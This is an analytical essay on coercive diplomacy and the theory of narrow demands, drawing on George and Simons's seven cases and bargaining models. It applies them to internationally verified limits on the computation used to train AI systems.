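# Narrow Demands in Coercive Diplomacy and the Enforcement of Limits on Large-Scale Computation

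## Coercive diplomacy, arms control and limits on computation

Coercive diplomacy is the use of threats to persuade an opponent to stop or undo something it is already doing. The state making the threat (the coercer) may also offer inducements and use a small amount of force to show that it is serious, but it wants the other state (the target) to comply without a war. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, offered concessions in return, and sent the navy to stop Soviet ships. The Soviet Union removed the missiles without a US invasion.

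Alexander George, an American political scientist who studied such attempts from the 1960s to the 1990s, largely developed the concept in this form. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George and Simons argue that a coercer improves its chances by demanding only what its own vital interests require and leaving the target's vital interests alone. That advice appeals to people who worry about artificial intelligence, some of whom want governments to cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI system. The state that has to accept such a cap may not consider it a small demand, even though it looks limited and exact.

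### Threats, and force without threats

Deterrence is the use of threats to persuade an opponent not to begin an action. The Western garrison in Cold War Berlin was a deterrent because both sides knew roughly what would happen if Soviet forces moved in. In 1966 the economist Thomas Schelling chose the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an opponent act or change course.

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explains the difference between deterrence and compellence by asking who has to move first. If I park my car across your road, I can wait, and the decision to collide is yours. If you want me to move my car, you have to drive at me so fast that only I can prevent the crash, which is harder to arrange and make believable. A compellent threat therefore needs a deadline, since otherwise the target can put off complying forever. It also needs a stopping point, because a demand to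 "go back" doesn't specify how far, as "stop where you are" does. One of Schelling's examples is from June 1945, when French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy and France meant to annex it. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army could not do without them, and it withdrew.

George would have called this coercive diplomacy, since Truman wanted an action reversed. He avoided Schelling's word, "compellence", because it covers aggressive threats as well as defensive ones, and he wanted a separate name, blackmail, for threats that make a victim hand over something of value without a fight. Herodotus records a clear case of blackmail, in which Persian envoys were to promise some Ionian cities that their houses and temples would be safe if they deserted their allies, and to threaten them with slavery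 if they refused. George also thought "compellence" suggests heavy or exclusive reliance on threats, while he had in mind a more flexible diplomacy in which the coercer also argues, offers things, and sometimes settles for a compromise.

The second reason has held up better than the first. Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, doubts that anyone can reliably sort threats into defensive and offensive, because the parties to a dispute will disagree about which is which. He draws on prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and feel losses more than equal gains. A state that has just lost territory usually keeps the old border as its reference point. If a rival then threatens it to stop it from retaking the land, it experiences the threat as a loss, whatever the rival calls it. Levy concludes that George's propositions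 also apply to aggressors, but that a coercer is less likely to succeed the more it tries to improve on the status quo.

Levy's version is more useful for computation. Suppose no treaty restricts AI training and one government orders another to stop a large project. The first will say it is defending itself against a dangerous change, and the second will say its project was lawful and the first is changing the rules. Both descriptions are reasonable, so it seems better to use "coercive diplomacy" for the method and leave open who is in the right.

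Brute force differs from all of these because it does not depend on the target's choice. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, contrasts taking what you want with making someone give it to you. The crisis over Iraq's seizure of Kuwait involved both. The United Nations used coercive diplomacy when it gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave. Iraq stayed, and a military coalition then used brute force to drive it out.

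Schelling adds that brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration. An air force can destroy a building full of computers, but bombing alone cannot make the target declare its next building and let foreign inspectors in. A verified limit on computation, meaning one that other parties can check a state is keeping, therefore usually requires persuading that state to cooperate.

### What "narrow" can mean

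Someone who advises a coercer to keep its demands narrow might mean that the target should have to give up little to comply, that the demand should state exactly what counts as compliance, or that the coercer should make no further demands afterward. These meanings are easy to confuse.

A landlord who tells a tenant to "try to be a bit quieter in the evenings" is asking for very little, but neither of them could say precisely what would satisfy the demand. "Be out by noon on the first of June" is exact, but the tenant loses a home. It is also final, because the landlord has nothing further to ask of a tenant who has gone. "Pay ten pounds more this month" is cheap and exact, but the tenant worries that the landlord will ask for more next month.

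George and Simons think that a coercer gains from making its demand small, exact and final. A small demand helps because the target's reluctance grows with the size of the demand. Exactness helps convince the target that the coercer knows what it wants, and it lets both sides recognise when the matter is over. Finality helps because a target considering giving way may fear that the coercer will later read the terms broadly, or take the concession as a sign that more pressure would win further concessions.

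Finality is the hardest of these for a coercer to supply, because wording alone does not produce it. Schelling points out that every coercive threat contains a promise. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. In deterrence, the opponent sees the promise kept each day that he stays back and nobody shoots. A coercer who demands that the target retreat a mile must promise not to demand a second mile, and can offer little evidence in advance except a long record of keeping promises.

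Hitler's demands in the 1930s show how far a coercer can get with a false promise of this kind. Levy describes each demand as specific, clear, and limited enough to weaken Britain's and France's motive to resist. Some came with verbal assurances, including the claim that this was his last territorial demand in Europe. A government that remembers the episode has good reason to treat a small demand as the first of several. It will then consider what it would give up over the whole series, so a demand that is minor on its own can amount to a major concession if the target does not believe it is final.

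It helps to use a separate term for each property. A demand is best called "narrow" only if the target thinks it would give up little by complying, and "specific" if it is exact. An "assurance" is a promise that the coercer will drop the threat and make no further demand if the target complies.

### Agreed limits and imposed limits

States also limit their weapons by agreement. In *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, Larsen and Wirtz (2009) define arms control as any agreement among states to regulate some aspect of their military capability or potential, such as the number, type, location or readiness of their forces. Arms control differs from disarmament because two rivals could agree to increase some category of weapon if that made war less likely in a crisis.

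Modern arms control rests on the idea that enemies have some interests in common. In a 1961 passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote that the military relation between potential enemies "is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides would like to avoid a war that neither wants, to spend less on preparing for one, and to limit the damage if it comes. Even so, they seldom reach agreements. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

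Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model when a deal will hold between two states, one of which could arm in secret while the other watches. If the watching state expects its rival to arm, it can respond with weapons of its own, sanctions, or war. Arming and responding are both expensive, so a deal that avoids them leaves a surplus that the two can share. The deal holds only if each side values compliance at least as much as cheating. For the state that could arm, this means that the benefits it would forfeit, weighted by the chance of detection, must outweigh what it expects to gain from secret arming. The two sides do not need to trust each other, but they do need enough monitoring to make detection likely. Monitoring can put the inspected state at risk, because an inspector who checks a military base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

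A victor can also impose a limit. Vaynman counts the Treaty of Versailles, which restricted Germany's forces after the First World War, as arms control. Germany signed it, so a signature doesn't show whether a state wanted the limit. What the state receives for complying is a better guide. Under an agreed limit, it receives something it values, typically its rival's restraint, and could lose that by cheating. A state under an imposed limit mainly avoids punishment, so another state must remain able and willing to punish it for as long as the limit is meant to last.

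One rough test is whether the state would still want the limit if nobody threatened it, provided the others kept to the limit too. The test is rough because threats never quite disappear. In their theory, Coe and Vaynman treat counter-arming, sanctions and invasion as equivalent, costly ways of answering a rival's arming, so even a bargain between equals rests partly on an unpleasant alternative. In mixed arrangements, several rivals agree on a limit for their own reasons and then pressure a holdout, a state that refuses to join and could defeat the purpose of the agreement from outside. The rivals' gains from the agreement are little evidence that the holdout will give way.

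### FLOP, chips and thresholds

Current AI systems get their abilities from training, in which computers gradually adjust a very large number of values inside the system until its outputs fit a body of examples. This takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. Each addition or multiplication is a FLOP (short for "floating-point operation"), and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run.

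The total depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they work and how long they run. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months, the total is 10²⁶ FLOP. Half as many chips running for twice as long would give the same total. A single computer performing 10¹² operations a second would need about three million years. Developers therefore buy AI chips, which are processors designed to do huge numbers of these operations in parallel, and house thousands of them in data centres with the necessary power, cooling and fast connections.

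A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies. The rule might require developers to report a training run or get permission for it, or it might forbid the run. Here, a compute limit means a rule that forbids or restricts training above the threshold. Proposals differ widely on where to set the threshold.

Limits on computation use the number of operations as a proxy for what the finished system might be able to do. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring each project to submit a safety argument for international approval. They judge that the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for that, so they use a threshold on pre-training (the first and traditionally largest stage of training) as a proxy.

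Computation is easier to monitor than algorithms, which people can carry in their heads, because it runs on physical chips that inspectors can count, watch with cameras and check again later. The AI chip supply chain is also narrow, so there are few places to watch. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because hidden sites may be hard to find and partly because developers are getting better at distributed training, which lets many separate sites work on one system. Once inspectors know where the chips are, the operator has to show that their unexplained working time is too short for a forbidden run. The run in the example above takes about 28 million chip-hours, so an operator with only five million unexplained chip-hours could not have carried it out alone at that speed.

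This method has several weak points. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given ability. Distributed training could spread a forbidden run over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors would have to watch fairly small facilities as well as giant ones. A threshold on pre-training also misses the computation used in later stages of training and in running the finished system. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that the vast majority of the technical methods they surveyed still needed years of research, but that physical access to data centres could often substitute for the missing technology. Verification therefore depends heavily on whether the state concerned will let inspectors in.

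A limit written in FLOP is therefore a specific demand, or can be made into one. How narrow it is depends on the target. A state with few AI chips and no plans to buy more gives up little, while a state that sees advanced AI as the basis of its future wealth or military strength may give up a great deal. The demand also seems unlikely to be final. If algorithms keep improving, a fixed number of FLOP will permit more capable systems each year, and the states that wanted the limit will have a reason to ask for a lower one. The target can foresee this. It will also know that the data centres it must open to inspectors may do commercial and military work it would prefer to keep private. This leaves the question of when a state would accept a verified limit on its computation because others insist on it.

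## George's framework and its seven cases

For the 1971 edition of *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George and Simons, with David Hall, studied three American attempts to coerce an opponent without a war, in Laos, Cuba and Vietnam. The 1994 edition adds four more: Japan in 1941, Nicaragua and Libya in the 1980s, and Iraq after it seized Kuwait in 1990. George and Simons count only two of the seven as clear successes, and they spend much of the book trying to work out what those two had in common.

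### The coercer's choices

A government attempting coercive diplomacy must decide what to demand, whether to make the target feel that time is short, what punishment to threaten, and whether to offer anything in return. It can communicate these decisions through actions as well as words. For instance, it can create urgency by setting a deadline or by putting forces on alert. The offer can be a small gesture that lets the target save face, or a concession large enough to settle the dispute. George thought that a threat too weak to succeed on its own might still work if the government added an inducement.

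George distinguished four variants of coercive diplomacy. An ultimatum consists of a specific demand, a deadline and a threat of punishment. In a tacit ultimatum, the coercer leaves at least one of these unspoken, perhaps by moving troops instead of naming a date. In the "gradual turning of the screw", the coercer warns at the outset that pressure will rise step by step, but sets no deadline. In "try-and-see", which is weaker still, the coercer makes a demand without an explicit threat or time limit, takes one step, and waits for a reaction before deciding on another. Governments often move between variants during a crisis, sometimes unintentionally.

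George also sorted demands into three types. Type A asks the target to stop before it reaches its goal, type B asks it to undo what it has done, and type C asks it to change its own government. He expected more ambitious demands to be harder to win. Levy thinks prospect theory explains why type B demands are harder to win than type A, since a target that stops forgoes a gain while a target that retreats gives up something it already holds. This distinction breaks down when the target already regards what it is reaching for as its own, as with lost territory.

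### Why a larger demand can weaken a threat

George's main claim is that the choice of demand affects how hard both sides will fight over it. A target deciding whether to comply compares what it would lose by complying with what it expects to suffer if it refuses, allowing for the chance that the coercer is bluffing. If the coercer asks for more, the target would lose more by complying, and a threat that would have been enough to secure the smaller demand may no longer be enough.

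The demand also affects the coercer's motivation. By "motivation" George means what each side thinks it has at stake, and the losses and risks it will accept as a result. A coercer that asks only for what its vital interests require will run large risks to get it. If it adds things it would merely like to have, it probably won't run the same risks for those, and the target may well realise this. So a larger demand requires a stronger threat, but also gives the target a reason to doubt the threat.

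If Kennedy had demanded the removal of Fidel Castro's government as well as the Soviet missiles in 1962, he would have been asking the Soviet Union to give up an ally and Castro to give up power. The United States had already lived with Castro for more than three years, so it would have been hard to convince anyone that it would risk nuclear war to remove him.

When the coercer cares more than the target does, George calls this an asymmetry of motivation in the coercer's favour. The target's belief in the asymmetry is what matters. The coercer can encourage this belief by limiting its demand, and it can make the target less keen to resist by offering an inducement.

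George advises the coercer to demand only what its own vital interests require and to avoid threatening the target's vital interests. These two aims can conflict. The coercer can achieve both if it finds a demand that matters a great deal to itself and less to the target, but no such demand exists if both sides regard the same thing as vital. The coercer might still find a large enough inducement, though George and Simons accept that some situations are wrong for the strategy. They think skill can help a coercer exploit favourable conditions but cannot make up for their absence.

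George did not think this logic could predict the outcome of a crisis. He doubted that anyone could measure the size of the demand, the target's reluctance, and how the target judged the threat, and then say how these combine. The logic also assumes a target that weighs losses and risks accurately, which real governments often fail to do. Formal bargaining models make parts of the argument more precise, but George used case studies.

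### Cuba and Japan

When American officials discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy demanded only their removal. He could have demanded an end to Soviet influence on the island, or a new Cuban government. The United States cared intensely about nuclear missiles so close to its coast, while the Soviet Union could withdraw them and still keep its ally. George and Simons therefore judge that the demand did not threaten vital Soviet interests.

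The threat was strong. American combat forces were gathering in the southern states, and after an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft was shot down over Cuba, Khrushchev seems to have concluded that an attack might be close. Kennedy also offered substantial inducements. He pledged not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. George argues that Kennedy put off discussing concessions until he had shown he was serious, because he feared that Khrushchev thought him weak. Levy credits George as one of the first to argue that Kennedy was willing to concede a good deal, and documents released later support that reading.

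Kennedy also slowed events down to give Khrushchev time to think. Some of Kennedy's advisers thought Khrushchev was capable of backing down, because they knew from studies of Soviet behaviour that old Bolshevik doctrine approved of retreat from overwhelming danger.

Cuba is therefore weaker evidence for narrow demands than it first appears. Kennedy combined a limited demand with a frightening threat and a generous offer, and nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them. George and Simons warn against giving the ultimatum sole credit for the success, and the same caution should apply to the demand.

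In the Japanese case the threat was also formidable, but the demand was very large. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and in July 1941 it obtained military concessions from the Vichy French authorities that amounted to an occupation of Indochina. Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States on 26 July, and a complete oil embargo followed in August, according to the military writer Dwight Jon Zimmerman. Japan depended heavily on American oil. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years. According to the newspaper, the United States demanded that Japan withdraw from China and Indochina and leave the Tripartite alliance with Germany and Italy in return for restored supplies.

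George and Simons treat the embargo as a tacit ultimatum. Washington set no date, but Japan's shrinking oil stocks had much the same effect as a deadline. Japanese leaders believed they could either give up their empire and their ambitions in Asia or fight a stronger country while they still had fuel. They decided to go to war by early December unless the United States softened its terms. Some American officials had doubted that Japan would even attack the Dutch East Indies for oil, and none of them seriously considered a simultaneous attack on American forces in the Pacific.

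A weak or unbelievable threat cannot explain the failure with Japan, because the United States had already carried out much of the punishment. George and Simons say the critical variable was the extreme size of the demand. Khrushchev had a tolerable way out in Cuba, whereas Japan's leaders thought every alternative to war was worse.

Roosevelt may not have been trying to coerce Japan at all. According to Scott Sagan's chapter on the case, Roosevelt had decided on looser restrictions, and Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, turned them into a total embargo by refusing Japanese requests for export licences. In *Pearl Harbor*, Vasquez and Owsiak (2025) conclude instead that Roosevelt knew the embargo was total and wanted war. If they are right, we can learn little about coercive diplomacy from the case, because Roosevelt did not want Japan to comply.

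The other question is whether Washington could have asked for less. The National WWII Museum's *The Path Through the Soviet Union and China to Pearl Harbor* argues that it could not. It rejects the idea that Roosevelt provoked an attack to get into the war with Germany, but holds that the United States could not abandon China if it wanted to keep the Soviet Union in the war against Hitler. On that view, both sides had vital interests in China, and this was one of the situations in which the two parts of George's advice conflict.

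George and Simons wonder how Japan's civilian leaders would have reacted in late November if Roosevelt's administration had offered the assurances and temporary arrangement it had considered and dropped, instead of restating its principles. They also grant, in a note, that one could question whether a settlement with imperial Japan was desirable. Narrowing a demand means giving up part of what the coercer wants, and the coercer may reasonably decide against it.

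### Laos and Vietnam

The Laos and Vietnam cases make a better comparison in some respects, because the United States faced the same North Vietnamese leaders in both, only four years apart.

In early 1961 the Pathet Lao, a communist movement with North Vietnamese support, was gaining ground against the American-backed Royal Laotian government. Kennedy gave up the previous administration's aim of keeping Laos on the anti-communist side and asked instead for a ceasefire and a neutral Laos, a type A demand. At first he signalled only that he was willing to accept less. The communist governments rejected the American proposal, and the Pathet Lao began a new offensive.

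He then added threats. In April he ordered American "civilian advisers" in Laos to put on their uniforms, a tiny step that suggested larger ones might follow, and he later sent forces to neighbouring Thailand. He also promised to withdraw the American military mission if the other side reciprocated. The Soviet Union wanted better relations with Washington and did not want a dangerous war in Laos, so it pressed its allies to accept. George and Simons suspect that Kennedy remembered this episode eighteen months later, when he decided to show resolve first in Cuba.

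In early 1965 Lyndon Johnson wanted North Vietnam to stop supporting the communist insurgency in South Vietnam. He ordered limited air attacks but gave no ultimatum, possibly because a refusal would have forced him either to reveal that he was bluffing or to begin all-out bombing, which might have brought in China or the Soviet Union. His administration was also addressing several audiences at once, so Hanoi was not told very clearly what it was supposed to do. Its leaders apparently thought Johnson was bombing to improve his position before negotiations. Johnson also publicly offered economic aid and said privately that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, could not resist it, but Ho turned it down.

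The difference in what Hanoi had at stake seems to explain a good deal. A neutral Laos left it well placed to pursue its main goal, unifying Vietnam. In 1965 Johnson asked it to give up that goal when it believed it was close to success. This is the exception Levy describes, in which the target already regards what it is reaching for as its own. Although Johnson only told North Vietnam to stop, he was asking for far more than Kennedy had.

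Moscow had urged compromise in 1961, while in 1965 China had more influence and encouraged Hanoi to hold out. The demand had also become vaguer as it grew, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### Nicaragua, Libya and Iraq

In Nicaragua the Reagan administration supported the contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government. Officials disagreed about what the pressure was meant to achieve, but George and Simons classify the case as type C because the administration hoped to see the Sandinistas fall. If complying with a demand means losing power, a government is worse off complying than continuing to endure the punishment. The policy also had little support at home and almost none abroad. George and Simons think that suitable assurances in 1984 might have produced an agreement that met most of Washington's regional security objectives without bringing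 down the Sandinistas. Central American leaders eventually negotiated their own formula, partly in response to the American policy, so the outcome is ambiguous.

The Reagan administration demanded that Muammar Qaddafi stop supporting international terrorist groups. (Libya's disarmament in 2003 was a separate episode.) European allies refused to join economic sanctions, and in 1986 the United States bombed Libyan targets. Qaddafi retreated to the desert and kept quiet for several months, and some of the allies then adopted measures they had refused before. Reagan had warned of further strikes if Libya resumed its support, but he did not follow through. George and Simons again call the result ambiguous, because it was hard to tell how much influence Libya had over the groups. A coercer that cannot observe the forbidden activity will have trouble knowing whether its threat has worked.

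The Kuwait crisis is the strongest counterexample among the seven cases to the view that a clear demand and a strong threat are enough. The United Nations began with increasingly severe economic sanctions, an example of the gradual turning of the screw, and moved to an ultimatum in late November 1990. The demand was exact, Iraq had lost Soviet support, and an unusually broad coalition had assembled an army. The Bush administration worried that Saddam Hussein would withdraw partially, which might have weakened the coalition while letting him keep some of his gains, but he did not withdraw at all.

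George and Simons suggest that Saddam found the ultimatum humiliating and thought accepting it would damage him politically. He also seems to have believed that Arab politics and Islamic feeling would break up the coalition. He apparently did not see returning Kuwait, which he had just seized, as a modest demand, though it looks like one from outside. He received little or no inducement to accept it.

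George and Simons sort the seven outcomes as follows.

| Demand | Success | Failure | Ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop (type A) | Laos | Vietnam | Libya |
| Undo (type B) | Cuba | Japan, Iraq | |
| Change the government (type C) | | | Nicaragua |

Types A and B each have one success in three attempts, and George and Simons conclude that the type has little to do with the result. The claim about demands can still hold, because type is a poor measure of how much the target gives up by complying. North Vietnam would have given up more by obeying Johnson's demand to stop than the Soviet Union did by obeying Kennedy's demand to undo what it had done. A coercer therefore cannot tell from a demand's form whether it is narrow.

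### The conditions that favour success

From these cases George and Simons draw eight conditions:

- The coercer is clear about its objective.
- The coercer is strongly motivated.
- The target believes that the coercer cares more about the dispute than it does.
- The target feels that it must respond quickly.
- The leadership is strong. This mainly concerns the coercer, but it helps if the target's leaders control their own forces. Khrushchev could order ships to turn round, while Japan's government had limited control over its commanders in China.
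- The coercer has adequate domestic and international support.
- The target fears an escalation that it would find unacceptable.
- Both sides know the precise terms on which the crisis will end.

Their summary table has nine rows, because it separates domestic from international support.

They consider four of the conditions especially important: the target's belief that the coercer cares more, its sense of urgency, its fear of escalation, and clear terms of settlement. Only Laos and Cuba met all four, and no other case clearly met more than one. In Iraq, Bush had a clear objective, strong motivation, and support at home and abroad but still had to go to war, which shows why the remaining conditions rank lower.

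Clear settlement terms are different from a clear objective. "Remove the missiles" states an objective, but the target may also want to know how the removal will be verified, and what it will get in return and when. Such details also give it some protection against further demands. They would not help if the demand were extreme, however, and a precise timetable for leaving office would not have reassured the Sandinistas.

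Urgency is harder to recommend. By definition, a coercer creates it only by using some form of ultimatum. Both successes involved one, but so did the failures against Japan and Iraq. A target may call an ultimatum a bluff, reject it as a humiliation, attack first, or accept just enough of it to divide the coercer's supporters. George and Simons doubt that success requires an ultimatum, but they admit that they cannot settle the question from their cases. A more recent book from HCSS, a Dutch research institute, uses a larger dataset to dispute the assumption that ultimatums are necessarily risky.

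### How much the cases can bear

Seven cases are very few for testing a list of nine conditions. There are 126 ways to choose four conditions from nine, so some set of four could easily appear in both successes and no other case by chance. George and Simons had better reasons for choosing their four, because they traced how each one affected decisions. But the two successes also resemble each other in ways unrelated to the list. Both were between Kennedy and Khrushchev, both fell within a two-year period, and in both the two men hoped for better relations afterwards. A different pair of leaders might have needed different conditions, or failed with the same ones.

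Addison (1997), in *Coercive Diplomacy American-Style*, counts two wins, three losses and two draws. He points out that all but two of the cases took place during the Cold War, and that many contain elements of all three types of demand. He thinks an empirical theory would need a much larger sample. Milosevic (2025) still complains that the theory lacks solid criteria for success.

George says in a note that he first drew the argument about demands and motivation from the 1971 cases, and later restated it as a matter of logic. Those cases, Laos, Cuba and Vietnam, therefore cannot serve as independent tests of it. The four later cases could, but none is a clear success. Japan and Nicaragua fit the claim that very large demands provoke resistance, but in none of the four did a coercer make a narrow demand and get what it wanted. The evidence for George's advice to make narrow demands thus still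 comes mostly from Laos and Cuba.

Three of the four main conditions are also hard to verify because they are beliefs in the target's mind. Historians usually have to infer these afterwards, and knowing how the crisis ended can lead them to assume that a target that gave in must have been frightened. George warned that it is circular to say coercion failed because the threat was not credible or potent enough, unless there is evidence from inside the target's government. He and Simons concede that they lack the data for a conclusive answer about Saddam's thinking in 1990.

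A policy maker has even less to go on, because knowing the right conditions for success does not tell him whether they are present. The Washington Institute's *Coalition Coercion* (1990), which appeared eleven weeks before the deadline for Iraq, listed three requirements: the threat of war had to be unmistakable, Saddam had to be convinced that he would lose, and he had to be persuaded that submitting was better than fighting. The list was sensible, and two of its three items concerned Saddam's beliefs. Some State Department officials expected him to seek a compromise once he faced a credible threat, and they were wrong.

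George and Simons say that no condition is sufficient for success, and with very few exceptions they avoid calling any condition necessary. This caution is honest, but it makes the framework hard to refute. If a coercer meets several conditions and fails, another factor may explain the failure. If it succeeds without one of them, that condition can be classed as favourable rather than necessary.

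Levy's assessment is sympathetic. He agrees that none of the main factors is necessary or sufficient, and he thinks much other research supports George's view that bullying without concessions is usually a poor strategy. His main worry about the evidence is that the book includes only cases in which a government chose to try coercive diplomacy. If leaders usually issue threats only when they think they care more than the target does, nearly every case would show that asymmetry, whether the threat succeeded or failed. The asymmetry would then look unimportant even if it had determined which threats leaders made. Levy concludes that such a study risks underestimating the importance of the conditions that lead governments to choose the strategy.

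## Why the size of a demand affects compliance

George restated his argument about demands as a matter of logic, but he doubted that anyone could say exactly how its parts combine. Bargaining theorists try to specify this by modeling a crisis as a game. They often start from the ultimatum game, which economists run as an experiment with small sums of money. One player proposes how to divide a pot, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing.

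Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, adapts this game to threats between states, and credits James Fearon with first using the basic model in international relations in the 1990s. In his version, the target already owns what is in dispute, and a refusal leads to war. The first version below is similar but uses a simpler kind of uncertainty. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

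### One demand and one answer

Suppose the target holds a province worth 1 and the coercer demands a share x of it. If the target refuses, they fight and the winner takes the whole province. The coercer wins with probability p. War reduces the coercer's payoff by k and the target's by c, whoever wins.

A target that gives in keeps 1 − x. A target that fights expects 1 − p − c, where 1 − p is its chance of keeping everything and c is the cost of the war. It therefore gives in if c is at least x − p. For example, if p is 0.5 and the coercer demands 0.65, the target gives in when war would cost it 0.15 or more.

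A coercer that knew c would demand exactly p + c, and the target would accept. Sechser points out that there would then be no wars. A stronger coercer would demand more than a weaker one, but each would get what it asked for.

Real coercers have to guess c. Suppose the coercer knows only that c lies between 0 and C, with every value equally likely. The target then accepts a demand x between p and p + C with probability 1 − (x − p)/C. If p is 0.5 and C is 0.4, demanding another hundredth of the province lowers the chance of acceptance by 2.5 percentage points.

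The coercer gets x if the target accepts, and expects p − k from a war if it doesn't. Weighting each by its probability, the coercer expects

[1 − (x − p)/C] × x + [(x − p)/C] × (p − k).

This is largest when x = p + (C − k)/2. If k is 0.1, the best demand is 0.65, and the target accepts it with probability 0.625. The coercer could have asked for 0.55, which the target would accept with probability 0.875, or for 0.5, which it would certainly accept.

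Demanding 0.65 instead of 0.55 triples the chance of war but raises the coercer's average payoff only from about 0.531 to about 0.556. The coercer also has to estimate its own cost of war correctly, because if that cost is actually 0.3, its best demand is 0.55.

If k falls to 0.02, the coercer's best demand rises to 0.69 and the chance of acceptance falls to 0.525. The target is no tougher than before, but the coercer takes a greater risk because war would now do it less harm.

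The game leaves out a good deal, including counteroffers by the target, and Sechser calls it only a first glimpse of the problem. It also assumes that both sides care only about what they end up with. In experiments, people often reject offers they think unfairly low, even though refusing costs them money. If governments behave similarly, large demands will fail more often than the formula predicts. That would fit George and Simons's suggestion that Saddam Hussein found the 1990 ultimatum humiliating.

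### When one side cares more

George's asymmetry of motivation has the expected effect in this example. Suppose the target values the province half as much as before, while its possible costs of war stay the same. It has less to fight for, so the probability that it accepts the demand of 0.65 rises from 0.625 to 0.8125.

But a coercer that knows the target cares less has a reason to demand more. Its best demand is now 0.85, which the target accepts with a probability of only about 0.56. The coercer gains more on average, but it is less likely to get its way peacefully than when the target cared more.

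The coercer's own stakes affect both the credibility of its threat and the size of its best demand. Let a be the value of the province to the coercer, and suppose the coercer may back down if the target refuses. It will fight only if a × p is greater than k. With p at 0.5 and k at 0.1, a must be above 0.2. Otherwise the threat is a bluff, and a target that knows this will ignore it. Once the threat is credible, raising a has the same effect on the demand as lowering k. Doubling a from 1 to 2 raises the best demand to 0.675.

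| Change to the example | Best demand | Chance that the target accepts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.65 | 62.5% |
| War costs the coercer 0.02 instead of 0.1 | 0.69 | 52.5% |
| The coercer values the province twice as much | 0.675 | 56.25% |
| The target values the province half as much | 0.85 | 56.25% |
| The target values the province twice as much | 0.55 | 75% |

The counterintuitive result in the last row arises because a target that cares more is harder to coerce with any given demand, so the coercer asks for less. Sechser reaches a similar conclusion about targets with a reputation for resolve, and infers that a successful threat is better evidence about the coercer than about the target. The coercer's adjustment of demands makes George's framework harder to test on historical cases. A historian who compared successes with failures without measuring the demands might conclude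 that an asymmetry in the coercer's favour made no difference or even made success less likely.

It also shows how much of George's advice consists of restraint. An asymmetry of motivation makes coercion safer only if the coercer keeps its demand modest. George had in mind a government that wants to avoid war, but the coercer in the game wants the highest average return and will accept some wars to get it.

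George argued in part that adding less important items to a demand would make the target doubt the threat. The game omits this effect. Its coercer fights for the whole province however much it asked for, so the size of the demand doesn't affect its willingness to fight. The game also makes every part of the province equally valuable, whereas Kennedy's interests in Cuba were concentrated on the missiles. Demanding Castro's removal as well would have added a lot to the risk of refusal and comparatively little to what he stood to gain. When interests are concentrated like this, a narrow demand can be best even for a coercer that is willing to gamble.

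Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, argues that a larger demand can make a state more believable. A state that insists on a full concession risks losing a compromise it might have had. A state that cared little about the difference between the two would be reluctant to take that risk, so the target can infer that a state that takes it probably cares. Sending this signal doesn't commit the state to war, because it can still decide not to fight if the negotiations go badly.

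Trager and George could both be right. Insisting that the Soviet Union remove all its missiles from Cuba, when it might have agreed to remove half, would suggest that the missiles mattered to Kennedy. Adding an unrelated demand would not suggest this, and might have made Soviet leaders wonder what he really wanted.

### Why strong states ask for too much

Sechser's chapter simplifies the coercer's uncertainty by assuming that the target is either tough or weak, and that war would cost a tough target less. Suppose that p is 0.5, and that war would cost the coercer 0.1, a tough target 0.1 and a weak target 0.3. Either target would accept a demand of 0.6, but only a weak one would accept 0.8. No other demand is worth considering, because a coercer willing to risk war with a tough target may as well demand the most that a weak one would accept.

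The coercer gambles on the larger demand if it thinks the probability that the target is tough is below a cut-off. This cut-off is the difference between the two targets' costs, divided by the sum of the coercer's cost and the weak target's cost. Here it is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If the coercer's cost falls to 0.02, the cut-off rises to 0.625, so the coercer may demand 0.8 even when it thinks the target is probably tough.

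Sechser assumes that military power reduces the coercer's own losses and increases the losses it can inflict. The second effect also widens the gap between weak and tough targets, so the coercer gains more when its target turns out to be weak. He concludes that stronger coercers will fail more often because they can accept more risk. They still do better on average than weaker ones.

This holds only when a strong state has more it can demand. In the first game, if the coercer's chance of victory rises to 0.9, the formula gives a best demand of 1.05, which is more than the whole province. The coercer can demand only 1, which the target accepts with probability 0.75. Any further increase in the coercer's strength makes acceptance more likely. The mechanism therefore seems most relevant when a strong state can keep adding demands, such as another piece of territory or a change of government.

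In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser reviews Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's different explanation of how easier warfare weakens threats. She argues that drones, contractors and a volunteer army have made American threats uninformative, because a threat that takes almost no sacrifice to make and carry out cannot show that the United States cares enough to persist. She finds that American threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards.

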